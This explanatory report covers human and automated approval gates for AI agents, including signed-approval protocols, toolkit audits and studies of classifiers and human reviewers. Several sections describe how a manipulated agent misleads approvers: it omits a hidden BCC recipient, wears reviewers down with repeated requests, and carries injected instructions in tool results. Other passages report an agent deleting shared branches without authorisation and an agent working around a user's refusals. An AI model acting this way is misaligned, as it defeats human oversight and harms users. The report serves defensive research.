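4. ASU checks the signature, marks the approval as used and runs the stored call. If the agent has meanwhile sent different details, ASU refuses to run anything.

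Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols, to prove that an action can run under an approval only if the user approved that exact action. The proof assumes that the user decides from the trusted part of the card, that only the phone's owner can register its signing key, and that the page on the phone shows the same action that the phone signs. When they dropped any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack. Because the first assumption is about the user's behavior, the proof can't establish that a real user will read the card.

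### An email with an extra recipient

Suppose a user asks an agent to email a weekly report to their boss. A manipulated agent prepares that email but adds a blind copy to an outside address, which the boss won't see. The table, based on an example from Kodathala and colleagues, compares two ways of asking for approval.

| | The agent's description | A card built from the call |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | The boss | The boss and the outside address |
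| Subject | Weekly report | Weekly report |
| Warning | None | The email has two recipients |
| The agent's explanation | The whole request | A separate box marked as untrusted |

Everything in the agent's description is true, but it leaves out the blind copy, so even a careful user has no reason to refuse. Kodathala and colleagues gave both versions to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved the request when shown the description and refused it when shown the card.

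The software security organisation OWASP lists this kind of deception as "Lies in the Loop". ASU's card also counters simpler tricks. It reveals hidden characters, flags long values and separates agent-chosen names from the card's own labels, so a misleading name can't pass as part of the card.

### How much the display helps

In a larger test, Kodathala and colleagues used 609 pairs, each combining a user task from AgentDojo with an injected one. The agent described the user's task while requesting the attacker's action, and a simulated approver compared what it saw with the user's request. The attack succeeded 54% of the time when the approver saw the agent's description and 3% when it saw ASU's card. Those 3% were actions that the policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page.

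This approver never missed a difference, so 3% is a best case. A second simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever the card included one. With this approver, attacks succeeded 54% of the time with or without the card. Removing the explanation reduced the rate to 5%. A designer who wants users to rely on the card should therefore hide the explanation or leave it out.

Showing only some of the details is also risky. When the agent described its actions honestly but the approver sometimes missed differences, 20% of attacks succeeded if the display showed only the payee and the amount, as a payment confirmation does. Showing the full card reduced this to 6%.

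The 15 models also judged 23 attacks and 11 near misses, which are harmless requests that might look suspicious. They refused 30% of attacks when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the card. But they also refused 16% of the near misses on the card, compared with none from the description. Much of this came from the test materials, which had placeholder text where a real email would have a message. The models cited the placeholder in 88 of their 103 refusals of harmless cards, and without those the rate would have been about 2%. The models did worst when the agent had swapped in a plausible value, such as an account number with two digits reversed, but they still caught 88% of those attacks on the card.

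Every approver that Kodathala and colleagues tested was either a language model or a simulation with assumed error rates, so the results can't show how often people would catch the same attacks. They do show that some displays leave out information that any approver would need. The simulated approvers also let all 97 of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks finish, with an average of 0.75 approval requests per task, so enforced confirmation needn't stop an agent from being useful.

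### A second device and repeated requests

Kodathala and colleagues found no measurable safety gain from asking for approval on a phone instead of on the computer where the agent runs, though many companies would expect one. A trusted dialog on the agent's computer performed the same as ASU in 137 of 140 combinations of attack and simulated approver. The other three differed because only ASU had an option to allow similar actions in future.

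None of these tests let the attacker control the computer's display, so the dialog was certain to work as well as the phone. The phone matters more for an agent that can run arbitrary programs on the user's computer, because such a program might be able to answer the dialog. An operator who runs the agent in a good sandbox may not need the phone.

Offering a standing approval, which also allows similar later actions, can make attacks less or more likely to succeed, depending on how carefully the approver reads. In one test, the agent tried to send a status email to a new recipient. An approver that read the main details of each card let the attack through 20% of the time without a standing approval and never with one, because ASU fixes the recipient. For an approver that often approved without reading, the rate rose from 30% to 70% with a standing approval, because a single careless tap also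 covered later emails.

Repeated requests remain a serious weakness. When the agent could ask as often as it liked, it eventually got a harmful action past the simulated approver every time. ASU allows one open request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals, but the attack still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time. Allowing three attempts may explain this. If an approver wrongly accepts one harmful request in five, an attacker with three attempts succeeds 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the time. Locking the agent out after a single refusal would reduce that to 20% but would also stop some honest agents after a misunderstanding, which may be worthwhile for a large payment.

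### Ten agent toolkits

Developers can add an approval step with a few lines of code in most agent toolkits, but the step often guarantees less than they might expect. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten of these toolkits, testing nine and inspecting the code of the tenth. Some had more than one approval mechanism, and others had none that a given test could measure.

Eight mechanisms could be tested for whether the action that ran was the one the user had approved. Three passed, including the one in OpenAI's Agents SDK. One resisted changes made through its normal interface but not changes to its stored data. In the other four, including those in LangGraph and Agno, other software that handled the paused task could change the action's details after the user had approved them.

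In five mechanisms, one approval could also run an action twice if someone restored the agent to an earlier state, much as restored agents repeated payments in Zheng and colleagues' tests. None of the seven mechanisms tested for repeated requests limited them. In five toolkits, a single model response could create 20 open requests. No toolkit produced a signed record that an outsider could check.

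An approval can cover the right action without clearly showing the user what that action is. MCP's approval feature keeps the details of the call on the server, where the agent can't change them, but the server can show the user any question. In one test, payments of 10 and 10,000 to different accounts produced identical questions, and both went through after the user's side accepted.

These results describe default behaviour, much of which a careful developer can fix. The audit also left out Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, which many programmers use, because their approval systems are proprietary.

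### What deployed products ask about

Wang, Li and Tian surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026, mainly from public documents (*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, 2026). Fifteen asked for approval while the agent was working, most of them for individual commands or calls. Some, such as Codex, let the agent work freely inside a sandbox and asked only when it needed to do something outside it. Devin, a coding agent, asked the user to approve a plan at the start and the finished code at the end.

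The most common requests gave users little help. A request to edit a file often showed the exact changes, but a request to run a command usually showed only the command, which many users can't interpret. Some products asked for permission with almost no context. Many also let users choose "always allow", which permanently widened what the agent could do without asking. Wang and colleagues found few products that helped users narrow these permissions again.

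They argue that people have to stay involved because a model can't know what a user wants but hasn't said. As evidence, they note that every system in their survey relied on people for approvals, rules or limits on access. Since then, some products have moved towards automated review. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes for its browser agent. In manual mode, Claude asks before it acts. In automatic mode, now the default in the newer version of the side panel, a safety check reviews each action and blocks any it classifies as unsafe, and Claude asks the user only when needed. The third mode skips both approvals and automatic checks.

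In every mode, Anthropic bars Claude from making purchases, creating accounts and permanently deleting files or messages. Claude also needs explicit permission to enter sensitive information or change permission settings. These rules match the principle that irreversible actions need the strictest control, but at least some of them must depend on a model's judgement. For example, Anthropic also bars Claude from carrying out instructions in emails or web pages, and ordinary code can't reliably recognise those instructions. Anthropic also writes that Claude never pauses to ask in the third mode, which is hard to reconcile with requiring permission for some actions in every mode.

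According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the agent may ask the user to take over to finish a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. This can be safer than a confirmation because the user sees the shop's own page instead of the agent's description of it. The user still has to check the basket and the delivery address, which the agent may have filled in. Google also "aims to ask" before the agent sends messages, changes data or submits forms, but it warns that the agent may buy something without permission and that the user is responsible if it does.

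OpenAI sorted the actions of its early browser agent, Operator, by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it, according to the *Operator System Card*. It required safeguards such as explicit confirmation for risky actions like completing a purchase. A later product, ChatGPT agent, refused high-risk actions such as bank transfers and required users to supervise it while it sent email, according to ITPro's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI's new agent for ChatGPT*. OpenAI has since withdrawn that product and directs users to ChatGPT Work and a cloud browser, according to its *ChatGPT agent* help page.

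According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, the browser's agent pauses on sensitive sites, such as banking sites, to make sure the user is watching. Supervision is weaker than approval of an exact action, because the user has to spot a mistake and stop the agent before it finishes. Safe Url, OpenAI's check on outgoing web addresses, is closer to approval of an exact action. According to OpenAI, when Safe Url asks for confirmation, it shows the user the information that the address would send out. The user can then judge the disclosure without relying on the agent's description.

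### Official guidance

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives companies more general advice. It recommends human approval before irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. It also recommends approval for other high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and for unusual behaviour, such as opening a database unrelated to the agent's work. Users should be able to add their own rules, such as a price above which the agent must ask.

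For higher-risk actions, IMDA prefers rules that the system enforces over instructions in a prompt. It also advises companies to deny an action by default if the approval system fails or the responsible person can't be reached. Without this default, an attacker could get an action carried out by making the approver unavailable.

IMDA wants approval requests to be short and clear, and to explain the risk without long logs. This is sensible, but it can conflict with the need for a trusted display. In its framework, IMDA praises a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent that explains complicated commands in plain language. The example explanation, for a database backup, ends by assuring the user that the command won't modify the original database. If the agent writes that assurance itself, a manipulated agent can write the same thing about a command that deletes the database. Ordinary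 code can reliably describe a payment or an email because those calls have a few well-defined parts, but it can't do the same for every command a programmer might run. For commands it can't describe reliably, a sandbox or a snapshot is probably better protection than a readable approval request.

Companies also have to decide how many actions should require approval. Kodathala and colleagues simulated approvers who became more likely to say yes with each request in a session. Attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when no actions required approval, 35% when all of them did, and 31% when only amounts and new payees did. In the last case, most of the successful attacks used actions that didn't need approval. The ranking changed with the assumed rate of fatigue, so a company would need to know how quickly real users stop paying attention.

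## Approval gates: how well people and automated reviewers judge

An approval gate is a control outside the model that holds an action until an authorised person or an automated reviewer releases it. A confirmation step is a simple gate where the user is the reviewer. Even if the gate shows the exact action and nobody can forge or skip the answer, it stops an attack only when the reviewer recognises that something is wrong. Kodathala and colleagues had to assume how often people miss a bad request and how quickly they tire, but Anthropic published measurements of both in August 2026.

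### What 1,053 testers approved

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run, because only the text had changed. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier, the language model that reviews Claude Code's actions in place of the user.

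The table compares the two results. Anthropic reports the totals and the two cases in which the reviewers disagreed, and the other figures come from subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. If either reviewer could stop a command, the two together would catch the classifier's 937 plus 6 that only the testers caught, which is 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. Adding a person to the classifier would therefore raise the catch rate by about half a percentage point.

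The gain is small partly because the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses instead of 6.

The result is much worse if a person can overrule the classifier, because a command is then blocked only when both object. That happened 137 times, or 13% of the total. Nobody had told these testers that a classifier objected, and a warning would presumably have made some of them check more carefully. Still, if a company lets users release blocked actions with one click, they could let through most of what its classifier catches.

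Testers also got worse during a session. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline in attention from answering many approval requests is called approval fatigue. It explains only part of the failure, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Asking for approval less often would help, but on these figures a typical tester still wouldn't be a good reviewer.

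The study probably understates how well people protect their own work. The testers weren't working on their own code and had no data to lose. Someone paid to finish tasks in a disposable environment may sensibly approve whatever comes up. The 13.6% figure is good evidence of how people click through prompts, but much weaker evidence of how an engineer would guard a live database. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the product that did better.

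### Approval in everyday use

Claude Code's ordinary users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. These high rates don't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts, because if one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them.

When Claude presents a plan for approval before it starts editing, users reject it 39% of the time, 13 times as often as they reject a single action. Most of these rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, since a user may just want a different approach. But users have to look at a plan to disagree with it, so they evidently give plans some thought.

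Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every command and another 43% allow any command to an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever code it receives, so allowing any command to it permits nearly as much as allowing every command. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts altogether. User review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, mostly because people had let actions through automatically.

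Programmers report similar habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they had become less careful over time, and 21% said they approved by default. One interviewee complained that careful reading defeated the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something."

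*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an eye-tracking study of programmers working with agents, distinguishes perceived oversight (how well people think they checked), behavioural oversight (what they did to check) and effective oversight (whether they found and fixed the planted defect). Salerno and colleagues' survey measures only perceptions, so its answers are limited evidence of how well people check. Anthropic's study measures something close to effective oversight, and its results are far lower than the survey's.

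### Rules that put off the decision

If people judge poorly during a task, they might do better by setting rules beforehand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions, 11 of which were required for the day's tasks. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

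One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on the actions that a model had not already allowed. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Ask about every action | Model decides first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
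| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than asking about every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Yan assigned the last participants to the rules group without randomising, but the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, among participants recruited earlier.

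The rules did little because most of them only postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they had to decide during the day, and they then approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, people had approved 133 on the spot. Both of the day's requests for private information were overreach, so choosing "never" for that category would have blocked no legitimate requests, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it.

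It isn't clear why people in the rules group approved more requests than the other groups. Those who chose "never" didn't see the matching requests, so the people who did see them were more permissive. That can't explain why the group blocked a smaller share of overreach, because that share includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had been cautious enough, but Yan's experiment can't test this. Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control, so their confidence didn't indicate how well they were protected.

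In the second group, the model referred all seven overreaching actions to a person, but people then approved 46% of them. As in Anthropic's study, a good automated reviewer loses much of its value when it refers doubtful actions to an inattentive person.

Yan's categories make people's judgment look somewhat worse than it was. The overreaching action people approved most often was a call to the airport to confirm the flight. In the first group, 88% approved it, and many people would welcome such a call. The experiment also put no real money or messages at risk. The assistant was overeager but not directed by an attacker, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to a request designed to deceive them.

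### Fatigue or justified trust

People may approve more of an agent's work over time because they are tired, or because the agent has earned their trust. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026, *Habituation at the Gate*) looked for signs of each in 11,429 reviews of pull requests that coding agents submitted to public software projects during seven months of 2025. They compared the earlier and later reviews of 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests.

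Approvals of the agents' pull requests rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers' comments on particular lines of code fell by 22% between their first and last reviews. These pull requests had not become smaller. Reviewers had not become more lenient in general either, since approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June.

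Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than trust does. They argue that reviewers with growing but justified trust would approve more while inspecting just as closely, whereas these reviewers commented less. That inference is weak, because better code gives reviewers less to comment on and justified trust is a good reason to check less. The agents did receive updates during the period, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved. Reviewers also took longer to respond (a median of 13.5 hours, up from 3.9), which may only mean that they had more work waiting. Even the later reviewers approved little more than a third of the time.

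Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent use gives some support to the trust explanation. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced some approvals with interruptions. This makes sense when users can still reverse what the agent has done, but it doesn't protect against a single irreversible action, because the interruption comes too late.

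The fall within a session, from 17% to 5%, looks more like fatigue. Every planted command was clearly dangerous, so a tester only had to read it to recognise the danger. A tester might have stopped reading because 50 harmless prompts made a dangerous one seem less likely. But past good behaviour is poor evidence that an agent hasn't been manipulated, because an agent that has made 50 honest requests can make a dishonest one immediately after it opens a malicious web page.

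Attackers can also exploit reviewers' fatigue, which is another reason to limit how often an agent may ask for approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down.

### How auto mode reviews an action

Automated review removes most of these requests by having a model answer them. Auto mode is now the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*, a page of Claude Code's documentation. Each action passes through a fixed order of checks, and the first one that applies decides it:

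1. The user's own rules apply first. A "deny" rule blocks the action, an "ask" rule prompts the user, and a narrow "allow" rule lets the action run. Auto mode sets aside allow-rules broad enough to permit almost anything, such as those for Python.
2. Actions that only read, and edits to files in the project folder, mostly go ahead without review. The user can inspect the edits afterwards through version control.
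3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

This order already sorts actions partly by reversibility, since the classifier mainly examines what the project's version history can't restore.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the filter allows an action, the action runs. Otherwise, the classifier reviews the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the filter, so few need the slower, more expensive second stage.

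In one example from Anthropic's own records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code project. The agent found matching branches on the shared server and tried to delete them. Auto mode is meant to block this, because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. In general, the classifier treats anything the agent chose as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

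The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. The credulous approver in Kodathala and colleagues' tests also did better without such explanations. Anthropic removes the tool results because injected instructions arrive in them. The classifier became worse at catching overreach when Anthropic included the extra text. When Anthropic instead removed the user's messages as well, the classifier blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

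When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and a person has to answer the next prompts. This limits how long a manipulated agent can keep trying. If each harmful attempt had an independent 7% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 20% of the time. When Anthropic's servers are responsible for the review but return no verdict, Claude Code denies the action, in line with IMDA's advice on failed approval systems.

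A language model can judge an action better than it behaves, so it may be useful to have one review another model's actions, or even its own. *SEAM* (2026) showed models the same screens in two roles, once as a reviewer asked whether to stop and once as an agent doing the task. With high reasoning effort, DS-V4.1 answered "stop" on 419 of 448 harmful tasks, yet as an agent it carried out 200 of those 419. GLM-5.3-Flash answered "stop" on 405 of 450 and carried out 164 of them. A separate review could have prevented these actions without a more capable model. But these counts cover only harmful tasks, so a reviewer that answered "stop" every time would score even higher.

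### How often the classifier is wrong

A useful reviewer also has to let harmless actions through. In March 2026, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic published figures on how often it blocked harmless actions and how often it allowed actions it should have blocked. The table compares the fast filter alone with the full two-stage review.

| Test | Actions | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
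|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary employee use, wrongly blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions, missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data, missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

At 0.4%, a session with 250 harmless actions would have about one wrong block, which usually means a single retry. The 17% is more worrying, and Anthropic calls it "the honest number" because the actions came from real sessions. It is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

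The second stage makes the agent more useful at some cost in safety. It removes most of the wrong blocks, but it also releases some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Let b be the share of actions that overreach, L the loss from missing one, and c the cost of blocking a harmless action. The fast filter alone is the better choice when

b × (0.17 − 0.066) × L > (1 − b) × (0.085 − 0.004) × c

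If one action in 1,000 overreaches and a wrong block wastes $1 of someone's time, this holds when a miss would cost more than about $780. The exact figure is unreliable because the rates come from small and different samples, but an operator still has good reason to use a stricter reviewer for irreversible actions than for other actions.

The classifier later improved. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Overall, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, it caught about half of those it had previously missed, but it missed about 2% of those it had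 previously caught.

The 7% applies to attacks built to find the classifier's weaknesses, so it doesn't estimate how much harm gets through in ordinary use, and an attacker who adapts may exceed it. A gate changes how often a harmful action runs but doesn't limit the damage when one does, so an agent that can empty a bank account still needs a transaction limit behind the gate.

### Whether to replace the person

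The best argument for automated review is that agents rarely get careful human review without it. A quarter of sessions started in a mode that skips prompts, and almost half of users wrote rules that avoid some of them, so many agents had no reviewer at all. The Trajectory Labs evaluation also supports automated review because no attack succeeded in auto mode, though few succeeded without it.

Anthropic also had a model grade real user sessions from May and June 2026. The sample included only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own modes and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The comparison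 also covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't measure the overall rate of harm in either mode.

Automated review also lets an agent do long jobs in which nobody could approve each step. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three finished pull requests in the morning.

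However, a classifier that replaces every human reviewer makes the same mistakes for all users. People make mistakes often, but their mistakes vary from person to person, so a large group of unreliable reviewers is fairly good at detecting an attack. Suppose an attacker finds a command that the classifier allows and gets it in front of 1,000 users' agents. With the classifier alone, perhaps nobody would notice. If the users also reviewed commands, and refused such commands as often as Anthropic's testers did, about 50 would refuse this one. The other 950 would still be unprotected, but one report could lead the company to fix the classifier within hours.

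Users may also have little say over how an automated reviewer decides. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compared commercial agents with research proposals and concluded that users often have to choose between many permission prompts and a model they can barely control. Claude Code does let users add their own rules, and it treats a limit stated in conversation, such as "don't push", as a reason to block. But the classifier rereads that limit from the conversation each time, so it can be lost when the software condenses a long session. This apparently happened with Summer Yue's instruction to her email agent. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

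Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems by hand, even though people in its own study missed 86% of dangerous commands. The advice makes sense if an engineer checking a few changes to a familiar system behaves very differently from a tester answering the fiftieth prompt of the day. That is plausible, but the study didn't measure it.

Some of its customers do work this way. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, switches out of auto mode when a session touches live infrastructure and verifies each tool call. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Both restrict auto mode for actions that are hard or impossible to undo.

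A drawback of manual mode in Claude Code is that the person currently replaces the classifier, so the two never check the same action. For the riskiest actions, an operator would do better to require both, with the person reviewing only what the classifier has allowed. The person's approval should never override a block, because that would turn the 89.6% in Anthropic's study back into 13%.

### Where to spend people's attention

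People's attention is limited, so a designer should save it for actions that can't be undone. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, which is about two in a task of 250 calls. A user asked to approve only those two is much more likely to consider each one carefully than a user asked 250 times. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, with undo available afterwards. That way, a user who isn't paying attention doesn't hold up the task and loses little if an action is wrong.

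The request should also show how serious the action is. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more closely than other requests. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts state whether someone can roll the action back, and how. Trusted code has to supply this information, as with everything else an approval displays.

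Plans are better suited to review than single commands. A plan gives people much more to judge than the one-line commands that Wang and colleagues found in most requests, which may partly explain why users reject plans so much more often. Users also see a plan before the work begins, when it is still easy to change direction.

But a user who approves a plan hasn't approved every action the agent later takes. A plan to "update the supplier's details" doesn't specify the account number, and the agent may read an attacker's email after the user has agreed. In Claude Code, the first option for approving a plan normally starts auto mode, so from then on the classifier reviews actions in place of the user. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends both a preview of the plan before consequential work begins and a separate confirmation when the next step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside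 the usual scope. For the plumber's invoice, the user would approve the plan to pay it and later confirm the exact amount and account.

Some systems predict what a person will allow from what they allowed before. This is risky because a system that learns from approvals given without reading will learn to approve dangerous actions too. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated clicks on "allow" as a preference. Yan proposes that the system suggest a narrow rule, such as one for a single recipient, and ask the user to confirm it.

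After one of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several of an agent's requests, the agent stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. A user who refuses a request to read a password file may object to reading that one file or to anything that requires the password, and a simple "no" doesn't show which. A gate could offer both kinds of refusal and enforce the broader one by removing the agent's access for the rest of the task.

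An operator can also test its own reviewers instead of relying on results from Anthropic's testers. It can occasionally replace the text of an approval request with a harmless imitation of a dangerous one, as Anthropic did, to measure how often staff catch it and how quickly they tire. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals by the same person. If staff still approve most of the planted requests, the operator shouldn't count their approval as protection. It should remove the agent's ability to take the irreversible action or have a person carry it out.
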